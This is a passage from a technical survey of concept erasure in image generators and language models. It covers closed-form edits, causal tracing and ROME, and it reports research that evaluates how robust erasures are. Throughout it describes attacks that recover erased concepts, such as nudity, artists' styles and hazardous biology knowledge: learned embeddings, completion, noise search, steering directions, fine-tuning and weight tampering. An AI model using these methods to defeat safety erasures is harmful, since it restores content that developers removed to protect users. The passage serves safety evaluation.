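The program solves this once for each key and value matrix, which takes less than a minute in total. For a name with several tokens, it uses the last token's vector.

The inverse exists only if the concepts' vectors span the whole space. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so a few concepts can't span it. Adding a penalty on the overall change, λ‖W − W₀‖², guarantees that the inverse exists. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends the method, notes that the penalty also helps preserve other concepts.

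With this penalty and a single concept to erase, the equation has a simple meaning. For any text vector u,

Wu = W₀[u + s(c* − c)], where s = c·u / (‖c‖² + λ)

The edit therefore moves every text vector in the direction from the erased name to its replacement, by an amount that depends on how much the vector overlaps with the name. If all vectors have length 1 and λ is small, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the name gets 90% of the name's shift, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets 20%. This changes close variants of the name, but also unrelated concepts that happen to overlap with it. Including a concept in P counteracts this only for that concept and its neighbours.

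Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on the same ten object classes as Erased Stable Diffusion, erasing one at a time without a list of concepts to preserve. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the other nine rose slightly, to 79.8%. With ESD-u, which trains everything except cross-attention, recognition was 12.6% for the erased class and 63.2% for the others. Recognition of churches, which ESD-u had often left recognisable, fell to 8.4%. The test prompts named the object, which is the input that the equation changes.

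The equation can also redirect many concepts at once. From a list of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. The FID on ordinary captions was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased, and 72.40 with 500 erased. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Sending 500 names to the same vector may also contribute, because it collapses many of the 768 dimensions that other prompts use.

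Solving the equation again for each new request does far more damage. When Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities one after another this way, recognition of 100 other celebrities fell to zero, as it had with concept ablation. In their examples, even an unrelated scene came out as black or noise.

### Editing the text encoder instead

The shift from c to c* doesn't depend on W₀, so it is the same in every layer. One could make a similar correction earlier, in the text encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue for this partly because the U-Net runs many times per image, so even a small change to it can have unexpected effects. They also observe that methods for editing the U-Net mostly change how it processes text.

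Their own method splits each token's vector into a small number of active features and suppresses the ones that the target concept activates but a list of ordinary concepts does not. The comparison with ordinary concepts is needed because "nudity" and "person", for example, share features related to the human body.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the two locations directly. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between searching for an addition to the prompt that makes the partly erased model produce the concept again and training the model on the altered prompt with the loss from Erased Stable Diffusion. A second loss keeps the noise predictions for 243 ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, close to the original model's.

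The table gives their results for nudity. The attack column shows how often a separate search for adversarial prompts made the model produce nudity. A lower FID means better images on ordinary captions.

| Training method | Part trained | Successful attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | U-Net | 73% | 18.18 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | 4% | 59.10 |
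| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 65% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.34 |

Training the text encoder blocked far more attacks with either method. With the original loss, however, it also ruined ordinary images, because every prompt passes through the encoder and that loss does nothing to protect other prompts. AdvUnlearn's second loss prevented most of this damage but made the model somewhat less resistant to attack. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for objects and styles, but resistance for nudity kept improving as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers.

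An edited encoder can work in other image generators that use the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues moved theirs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 without further training, where it cut the attack success rate from 96% to 16%. It was less effective in two models that other developers had adapted more heavily, cutting the rate from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper and from 83% to 43% in Protogen.

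The same modularity makes the edit easy to reverse, because a user can put the original encoder back. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid this weakness.

### How a language model recalls a fact

A language model keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, adds an update computed from that token's vector alone. The same layers process the question, supply the fact and produce the answer, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out which parts do what.

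Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They run the prompt normally and save every internal vector. They then run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

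Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 points when that vector was at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found the same general pattern in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

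Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the steps between the name and the answer by blocking attention between chosen tokens. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of the same two models. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Recall usually has three steps:

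1. MLPs in the early layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector for the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention uses the relation to pick out "Apple" from the vector for Beats Music.

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. This indicates that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

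Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into a ranking of words to see what it contained. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked words for a typical subject were related to that subject. For the average of the name's initial token vectors, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The knowledge therefore comes mainly from the layers rather than the initial token vectors.

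If the name comes first, this enrichment also happens before the model has read the question. A token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens, so the vector for "Beats Music" is the same whether the question that follows is about its owner or its founders. Preventing one answer therefore does not stop the model from retrieving other facts about the company.

### Editing a fact and finding where the model stores it

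Meng and colleagues used their results to design an edit, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris. It treats the second matrix of an MLP as a table that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The new matrix is

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

where C records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k confirms that the new matrix returns v. If C is the identity matrix, this is the single-concept edit for Stable Diffusion with λ = 0. The resemblance is no accident, because Gandikota and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the one in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which extends ROME to many facts. In this case, researchers adapted a language-model technique for images.

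With the same algebra, one edit changes much less in a language model than in an image model. For an image model, the key is the text encoder's vector for "Van Gogh", and the replacement value comes from passing the vector for "art" through the original matrix. One edit changes everything that the name contributes through that layer. For ROME, the key comes from inside the language model, averaged over 50 random openings followed by the subject's name. ROME then searches for a value vector that makes the model output "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is. The edit is designed to replace one fact and keep the rest, so erasing a subject this way would require an edit for every fact about it.

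In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such edits work best where the model stores the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how important different layers were, then used ROME to write in a false answer at one layer at a time. They scored an edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

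Tracing results did not predict how well edits would succeed. Their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where methods of this kind usually edit, yet edits at layer 6 achieved an average score of 99%.

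Hase and colleagues also tested several other editing goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

These results do not invalidate tracing, because overriding a fact is different from storing it. A new signal at layer 6 can determine the answer even if later layers would have supplied the old one. A successful edit at some layer is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored in that layer or that it has been erased. ELM's adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B fit the finding that early layers enrich the subject's representation, but Gandikota and colleagues' comparison of different layers justifies that choice better than any map of stored facts.

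### Many routes to the same knowledge

The structure of a language model creates several problems for erasure that redirecting a name does not solve.

First, prompts can elicit the same fact through different subjects. The model produces ROME's key for the Space Needle when it reads that name. A prompt such as "Seattle's most famous tower is the" has a different subject and produces a different key, so the edit should have little effect on it. This problem is milder in image models, because a synonym still passes through the edited matrices, and the edit affects it in proportion to its overlap with the name.

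Second, a language model can work out a missing fact from others. Suppose training has removed the Space Needle's location, but the model still knows that the tower dates from the 1962 World's Fair and that Seattle hosted that fair. It can combine these facts to recover the location. Removing them as well would damage its knowledge of Seattle and of world's fairs. A developer therefore has to judge how far the erased concept extends, because no equation determines it.

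Third, much knowledge has no name to redirect. "Van Gogh" identifies a painter's style reasonably well, but "hazardous virology" covers thousands of facts and procedures, and a question can raise most of them without using that phrase. ELM therefore has to define its target by example.

### Image content that the prompt does not name

Image models also store knowledge outside the layers that read the prompt, so the contrast is less sharp than this account suggests. In Gandikota and colleagues' test on the 4,703 inappropriate prompts, redirecting "nudity" to an empty prompt reduced detected nudity by 49%. ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention, reduced it by about as much. ESD-u, which changes layers outside cross-attention, reduced it by 64%.

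An edit tied to the word "nudity" has less to act on when the prompt doesn't contain that word. ESD-u also changes many more weights, which could explain part of its advantage, and it altered unrelated images more. Still, the result is evidence against Tian and colleagues' argument that removing a concept from the text vectors is enough. It may be enough only when the prompt's words express the concept, because the image network can also supply it by association.

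### Image models that mix text and image tokens

Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, replace the U-Net with a transformer and use joint attention, in which text and image tokens form one sequence and can attend to each other in every layer. The text vectors therefore change as they move through the network, partly in response to the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, so one equation can specify the edit for every layer. In FLUX, the vector for "Van Gogh" in a middle layer depends on the computation before it, as a subject's vector does in a language model.

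*FlowErase-RL* (2026) tested earlier erasure methods on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX that generates images in few steps. EraseAnything trains low-rank adapters designed for FLUX, while Differential Vector Erasure leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's predictions during generation. FlowErase-RL uses reinforcement learning. For nudity, it generates several images per prompt and rewards those that a detector classifies as safe and that match a version of the prompt without nudity. This reward depends only on the finished image, so the method can be used without knowing where the concept enters the network.

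The first column of results gives the number of exposed body parts detected across the 4,703 prompts. The Van Gogh column gives the share of images that a classifier still assigned to his style. The last two columns give object recognition after erasure as a share of recognition before it.

| Method | Exposed body parts | Van Gogh | Erased objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 602 | not given | 100% | 100% |
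| Erased Stable Diffusion | 419 | 4% | 55% | 55% |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 6% | 79% | 72% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 201 | 8% | 4% | 19% |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 4% | 1% | 98% |

Erased Stable Diffusion left 70% of the nudity detections, compared with 17% in its original 2023 test. It did even worse on objects, damaging the erased objects and the others equally. It matched the new method on Van Gogh's style, but that test used only 50 prompts, so the differences between methods may amount to one or two images.

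*FlowErase-RL* attributes the failure of older methods to FLUX's different design, but its experiments do not separate the effect of joint attention from that of other changes. Ziv and Sharif's results suggest joint attention is not the main obstacle, because Erased Stable Diffusion removed most of the nudity from FLUX Dev's images, as counted by one detector. FLUX Dev has the same architecture as Schnell but takes more steps to generate an image.

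Guidance may also matter. The experiments on Schnell used a guidance scale of 1, so guidance did not amplify the reversed contribution that accounts for much of Erased Stable Diffusion's effect.

Erasing several concepts together is harder. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) erased 12 concepts, spanning nudity, artistic styles and objects, from FLUX.1 Schnell. When they used Erased Stable Diffusion on all 12 at once, 482 of the 602 nudity detections remained. FlowErase-RL left 168, but the FID rose from 21.98 to 64.74, a severe loss of image quality.

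Their solution resembles the on-policy distillation that CUSE and FASD use for language. They train 12 teachers, each with one concept erased, then train a single student to match the relevant teacher on the student's own half-finished images. The original model serves as a thirteenth teacher for ordinary captions. The student's images had 66 nudity detections and an FID of 21.11, so it erased nearly as much nudity as the best single-concept model without losing image quality.

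Models with joint attention can still have a distinct point where the prompt enters. Kumar and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and the autoregressive generator Infinity all pass the text encoder's output through a narrow layer before it reaches the main network. Their method, BLOCK, replaces that layer with a small network that reproduces its output from a few active features at a time. Training this network requires only the layer's inputs and outputs, so there is no need to run the image generator. BLOCK then finds the features that a concept's tokens activate and redirects them.

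On FLUX, BLOCK removed artistic styles with an accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than competing methods. Kumar and colleagues describe the edit as persistent even for someone with full access to the weights, because the model cannot run without the replaced layer. A user therefore can't undo the edit by deleting that layer, but could copy the old layer back from the original weights, which are public for these models.

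## Recovering erased concepts from image models

To test whether an edited model can still generate an erased concept, researchers leave its weights alone and change its inputs. Copying a layer back from the original weights can't answer this question because it undoes the edit. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent Erased Stable Diffusion even with access to the weights. Later that year, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested that method and six others, and recovered erased concepts from all seven.

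### Learning a new word for an erased concept

Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the erased model, knows which erasure method the developer used and can find pictures of the concept, but cannot change the weights. Their attack, concept inversion, adds one invented word to the model's vocabulary and adjusts that word's vector until the frozen model accurately predicts the noise added to the example pictures. The attacker then uses the invented word in place of the erased name in an ordinary prompt.

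The object tests used ESD-u, the variant of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains the layers outside cross-attention. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object in the generated images. "Name" means the prompt used the object's real name, and "new word" means it used the invented one.

| Object | Original model | ESD-u, name | ESD-u, new word | Concept ablation, name | Concept ablation, new word |
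|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% | 87.4% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
| Average of ten objects | 77.9% | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.04% | 45.5% |

Recovery was almost complete for parachutes and much weaker for golf balls, so the averages are a poor guide to any one object. Concept ablation looks somewhat more resistant to recovery on these objects, but Pham and colleagues used pictures of kangaroos as the anchor for every object, whereas Kumari and colleagues had recommended a category broader than the target. Later experiments found that unrelated anchors suppress a target more strongly than broad ones, so the recommended anchors might have left more to recover. For two celebrities, concept ablation was less resistant than Erased Stable Diffusion,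 with recognition rising from 1.9% to 76.6%, compared with 0.4% to 60.7%.

Artistic styles also returned. Fifty participants rated from 1 to 5 how closely images matched an artist's real work. Across the seven methods, the average rating rose from 1.31 for prompts with the artist's name to 3.7 with the invented word. For nudity, the models produced more exposed body parts after the search than the original model had. That comparison is uneven because the researchers added the invented word to the front of all 4,703 test prompts, most of which had not led the original model to produce nudity.

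Pham and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their search can "fully" circumvent all seven methods. Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to pay less attention to the concept's name, kept churches and English springers at 0% and chain saws at 0.2%, although its average over the ten objects rose to 44.6%. In the few cases where the search failed, the erased model sometimes also drew unrelated subjects poorly.

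### Could the search have taught the model the concept?

The example pictures contain information about the concept, and the search could have encoded it in the new vector. A successful recovery would then show how expressive the vector is, but not what the erased model had kept. Pham and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of search on models that had seen little or nothing of a concept.

The first test used four film characters and the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to check the training data, has many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales. Few pictures of Gwen Stacy turned up, and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection did. Searching for a vector that produces a given character worked much better for the two common characters than for the two rare ones. A tighter comparison used two small diffusion models trained on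 handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Searching for a vector that produces zeros worked worse on the model trained without them.

If the search can't easily introduce a new concept, its success on an erased model must depend on information the model retains. However, Pham and colleagues show only sample images from this control, without success rates. A model trained only on the digits 1 to 9 has also learned few parts that could be combined into a zero, whereas an image generator trained without churches would still have learned to generate towers, arches and stained glass. The control is therefore more convincing for a specific face or character than for a building.

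A vector learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also made the original Stable Diffusion generate images in that style. A vector that exploited a quirk of the erased model would probably not have worked on the original. Both results support Pham and colleagues' hypothesis that these methods act like input filters, which change how the model responds to the concept's name and similar inputs but leave other vectors that produce the same images.

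### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Input filtering explains why a new word can recover an erased concept, but not what more thorough erasure would look like. Lu and colleagues, including Pham and two developers of Erased Stable Diffusion, propose two mechanisms for erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept but steers away from it when a prompt calls for it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept at all, even without a prompt.

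Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. The probability of an image x under a prompt c is

P(x|c) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x)

Avoidance changes the second factor, which links the image x to the concept's name. Destruction lowers the first factor, P(x), for every image of the concept. Another input v with a high P(v|x) can therefore recover the concept after avoidance, but changing the input helps much less if destruction has brought P(x) close to zero.

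Erased Stable Diffusion and concept ablation both train models for avoidance. The formula in Erased Stable Diffusion describes destruction, because it lowers P(x) for images that fit the concept, but the loss trains only the model's response to the concept's name.

### Three ways to test an erased model

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods with several probes that each leave the erased model's weights fixed:

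- A learned embedding changes the word for the concept and leaves the generation process alone. This is concept inversion again, with different settings.
- Completion keeps the original prompt but changes the starting point. The unedited model performs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image.
- Added noise also keeps the prompt. It puts extra randomness into every denoising step, so the image can drift away from the path that erasure taught the model to follow.

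Gradient ascent erases a concept by reversing the ordinary training loss, as Kumari and colleagues' baseline did. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, much as Eldan and Russinovich subtracted a reinforced model's logits. RECE extends the one-equation edit of Unified Concept Editing by repeatedly finding vectors that revive the concept and erasing them too. STEREO alternates between erasing the concept and searching for such vectors, then returns to the original model and erases everything it found in one pass.

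The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column shows this share for unerased concepts.

| Method | Name | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
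| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful and differ by less than five points when the prompt is the concept's name, but they differ by more than 70 points when the learned embedding is used instead. The three methods that resisted the embedding also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

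That damage can explain only part of the gap. A model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw the erased concept, even if it retains the concept. But gradient ascent kept about 73% of ESD-x's accuracy on unrelated concepts, and the same proportional loss would lower ESD-x's 65.9% to about 48%, not to 0.6%. Gradient ascent must therefore have harmed the target far more than other subjects, as one would expect if it destroys the concept.

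In the completion test, the erased model finishes an image that the original model has worked on for ten steps. ESD-x turned 54.8% of these images into the erased object when given the prompt it had been trained to avoid. The model erased by gradient ascent received the same kind of partly finished images and turned only 3.2% of them into the object, which shows that the rough layout from the first ten steps does not make the object recognisable regardless of what the erased model does next.

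The added-noise results need more careful interpretation because Lu and colleagues made 24 attempts per prompt, each with different noise settings, and used CLIP to choose the image that best fitted the prompt. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of showing the concept, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.985²⁴, or about 30%, close to the figure for ESD-x. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-ran the probe with a single attempt on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, and it succeeded only 4% of the time on average. At such a low rate per attempt, the concept appears occasionally but cannot be produced reliably on demand, though this still matters to a developer who releases a model to thousands of users.

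### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

Each probe reveals only the failures that can be triggered through the input it varies. RECE is the clearest example. Lu and colleagues also searched for ordinary prompt text that would revive the concept, which succeeded 7.2% of the time for RECE and 21.0% for ESD-x. But a learned embedding recovered the concept from RECE in 58.2% of images. Text prompts can supply only the vectors that real tokens produce, while a learned embedding can take any value, including many that RECE's own search had not found.

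STEREO passed both of those tests but failed a third. Its completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran the first ten steps instead of the first five. STEREO may mainly stop the model from starting an image of the concept, while leaving it sometimes able to fill in the detail once another model has set the layout. A search over words would not reveal this, because the erased model still runs the early steps whatever the word.

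In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, added noise brought back a church after both the learned embedding and the text search had failed. They also trained a small classifier to recognise an erased concept in half-finished images and used it to steer generation. This revealed traces of concepts in models that had withstood other probes, but the classifier supplies some information about the concept, as the example pictures do in concept inversion.

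### What editing only the prompt pathway leaves behind

ESD-x and ESD-u share a training target, but ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u changes only the other layers. The learned embedding recovered twice as many images from ESD-x as from ESD-u. Completion recovered about 50% more images from ESD-x than from ESD-u after ten steps, and about 17% more after five. The two variants did about equally well on unrelated concepts.

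The likely explanation is that ESD-x leaves the layers that draw the object unchanged. They can still draw it if a text vector gets past the edited matrices or if a half-finished image already shows the object. ESD-u changes layers used in every prediction, including the one with no prompt, so training them to avoid a church when the prompt is "church" probably also lowers P(x) for churches a little. Unified Concept Editing and RECE also edit only cross-attention, and the learned embedding recovered the concept from both in well over half the images, which is consistent with this explanation.

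ESD-u is still far from destroying a concept. Under added noise it did nearly as badly as ESD-x. Lu and colleagues recovered objects from ESD-u in 31.8% of images, while Pham and colleagues had recovered them in 60.1%. The two groups used slightly different objects, trained their own erased models and ran their searches with different settings. A recovery rate is therefore a lower bound on how much can still be recovered, and the gap between ESD-x and ESD-u measures the difference in how hard the concept is to recover with one particular search.

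### Cases that fit neither mechanism

Lu and colleagues say that the division between avoidance and destruction is not absolute. Models erased with the task-vector method resisted attempts to recover the concept through learned embeddings and completion, which suggests destruction, yet they could fill in recognisable parts of an erased object when given a picture with the middle masked out.

Results from that masked-picture test, called inpainting, don't fit the account well in general. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the images completed by the seven erased models, compared with 78% for the original. The mask covered only about a fifth of the picture, so the classifier probably recognised many objects from the rest. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone avoid this problem. They were 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u, compared with 29.5 for the original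 model. On this measure, gradient ascent restored slightly more of the concept than ESD-u, even though gradient ascent supposedly destroys the concept and ESD-u supposedly avoids it. The difference is small compared with the variation between images.

Avoidance and destruction seem better treated as two quantities than as two classes of method. An edit can weaken the link between a concept's name and its images, and it can lower the probability of the images themselves. Most methods do both, to different degrees. This makes it easier to describe ESD-u and STEREO, which are awkward to classify.

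Destroying a concept may not have to damage the rest of the model so much. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood concept inversion but reduced image quality, while RACE, another method built for robustness, remained vulnerable. SuMa's own method maps the target onto a close neighbour, for example turning garbage trucks into semi-trailer trucks. It resisted attack about as well as STEREO and preserved the model's other abilities better. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero, was the most robust method against prompts found by search to produce nudity. Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing did notably worse. Those tests changed only the prompts, and RECE's results are a reason to be cautious about concluding from them that removing neurons destroys the concept.

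### Recovery with no prompt at all

If avoidance depends on the prompt, an empty prompt should expose anything the model retains of the concept. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) took pictures of erased concepts and searched for starting noise that would make the erased model regenerate them. It found such noise for every method tested, including Erased Stable Diffusion, and the noise was statistically plausible as ordinary random noise. The version published in 2025 suggests that fully erasing a concept "may be intractable".

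Recovering an image by searching for starting noise does not prove that the model remembered it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use this kind of search in *TINA+*, with an empty prompt throughout. They found that an unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialised network reproduce the target picture. That network had never learned anything, so the search itself must have supplied the picture.

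Their remedy uses the known behaviour of noise. If a clean compressed image x₀ has d entries and keeps a fraction a of its squared size at some step, adding random noise gives an expected squared length of

a‖x₀‖² + (1 − a)d

The false reconstructions passed through intermediate images whose squared length fell far below this value. Xiang and colleagues penalised such paths, and this suppressed the false reconstructions in the untrained network. The constrained search still recovered concepts from models produced by twelve erasure methods, including cases where searches over text had largely failed.

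This control is stricter in one way than the one in Pham and colleagues' study, because it tests a network that certainly has no knowledge. But it omits the more relevant comparison, a capable image generator that never saw the concept. Such a model has learned about edges, textures and many similar objects, so a search might be able to steer it along an ordinary path to a picture of something new. Without that comparison, these results are strong evidence that the broken link from the text is not the only thing preventing the model from producing the image, and weaker evidence about how much of the specific concept survives.

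### Adding a direction from the original model

Shi and colleagues changed the erased model's internal activations without changing the prompts or weights. They recorded how the original model's activations differed between matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a few active features, to select 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They combined these features into one fixed direction and added that direction to the erased model's activations while the model generated new scenes.

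They counted a concept as recovered if this worked at least 20 percentage points more often than adding a random direction. By that standard, they recovered 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects. The two failures among the objects were both with ESD-u:

| Erased concept | Recovered from ESD-x | Recovered from ESD-u |
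|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% |

Recovery was not higher from ESD-u than from ESD-x for any of the 13 concepts, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results from quite different probes. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the concept. The bicycle scores also overstate how well the technique works, because the images filled with repeated frames that displaced the person specified in the prompt.

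The added direction, unlike a learned word, comes from the original model, and it could make a concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only that erased models still respond to the direction, not that they have retained the concept. Adding a direction for the wrong concept worked only 4% of the time, so the direction's content matters, but this result does not show whether the knowledge of the concept comes from the erased model or from the direction.

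The percentages are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues ran each test with two ways of choosing the layers, reported the better result, and had seen some test results before fixing the design. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new images for cats erased with Unified Concept Editing, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with 76% in the main experiment and none with a random direction. In a single test on FLUX, the chosen direction did barely better than a random one, with 11 successes out of 48 compared with 8. The low scores for styles may also be due to how the direction was built. A simpler direction that used all the activations, not just 30 features, recovered styles in 37% of cases, compared with 24%.

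### Recovery that nobody intends

All of these probes assume someone who is trying to recover the concept and cannot change the weights. But people who download an open model often fine-tune it on their own face, product or drawing style. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) finds that this ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or reverse an erasure, and treats resistance to it as a separate requirement from resistance to adversarial prompts.

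They trace part of the problem to particular attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Some heads barely change when users fine-tune a model on unrelated subjects. After such fine-tuning of an erased model, these stable heads produced outputs closer to the original model's than other heads did, so an erasure that depends on changing them may be easy to lose. Their method keeps the stable heads fixed during erasure and edits other parts of the model, which made concepts less likely to return after several kinds of fine-tuning.

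## Recovering erased knowledge from language models

Most recovery tests on image models keep the weights fixed and search for an input that brings the concept back. Researchers have run similar searches on language models, but they recovered the most knowledge by changing the weights, usually by briefly training the erased model on related text, a test called relearning. If a few training steps restore knowledge that would take far longer to teach from scratch, the erasure probably left most of it in place. Relearning matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can do it.

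### Tests by ELM's developers

Without changing any weights, Gandikota and colleagues first attacked models that had been erased with ELM. They searched automatically for a string of tokens that would make a model begin answering a hazardous question. The search uses the model's gradients, so an attacker needs access to the weights. It found working strings for the original models within 200 steps but found none for the ELM models after more than 5,000. Another search method also failed.

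This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the number of steps suggests. The search looks for strings that make a response open with a particular phrase, but ELM's fluency training trains the model to change the subject at that point. The search therefore had to overcome this behavior before it could reveal any knowledge. A model can change the subject and still retain the knowledge, as Zephyr-7B did after training without the erasing loss. Gandikota and colleagues used only open-ended questions in these attacks, so such a model could have passed.

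They also trained the erased Zephyr-7B on the forget set again, using the ordinary loss for predicting text. Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2% on the WMDP biology questions and from 27.2% to 29.4% on cybersecurity. The model regained 36% of the accuracy it had lost in biology and 13% in cybersecurity. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but with more difficulty. They give no baseline for that difficulty, since they do not say how long they trained or how other erasure methods fared under the same training.

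### Stronger attacks on ELM

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compared eight erasure methods under the same attacks. Rohit Gandikota, the first author of the ELM paper, is a co-author. The researchers used each method to erase hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving eight versions of the model during each method's training. They attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model by altering its internal vectors, removing some of its weights or training it further.

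For each method, they reported the version with the highest value of

[(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

where W is accuracy on the biology questions, U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and the primes mark scores after erasure. A value of 1 means that biology accuracy fell to chance and general ability did not change. ELM lowered W from 0.70 to 0.24 and U by about 0.03, which gives 0.95. Only representation rerouting, which trains the activations for hazardous text to point in new directions, did better, at 0.96.

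The table shows biology accuracy before and after the attacks. MT-Bench, the conversation test, measures how well each model wrote before the attacks.

| Method | After erasure | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
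| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

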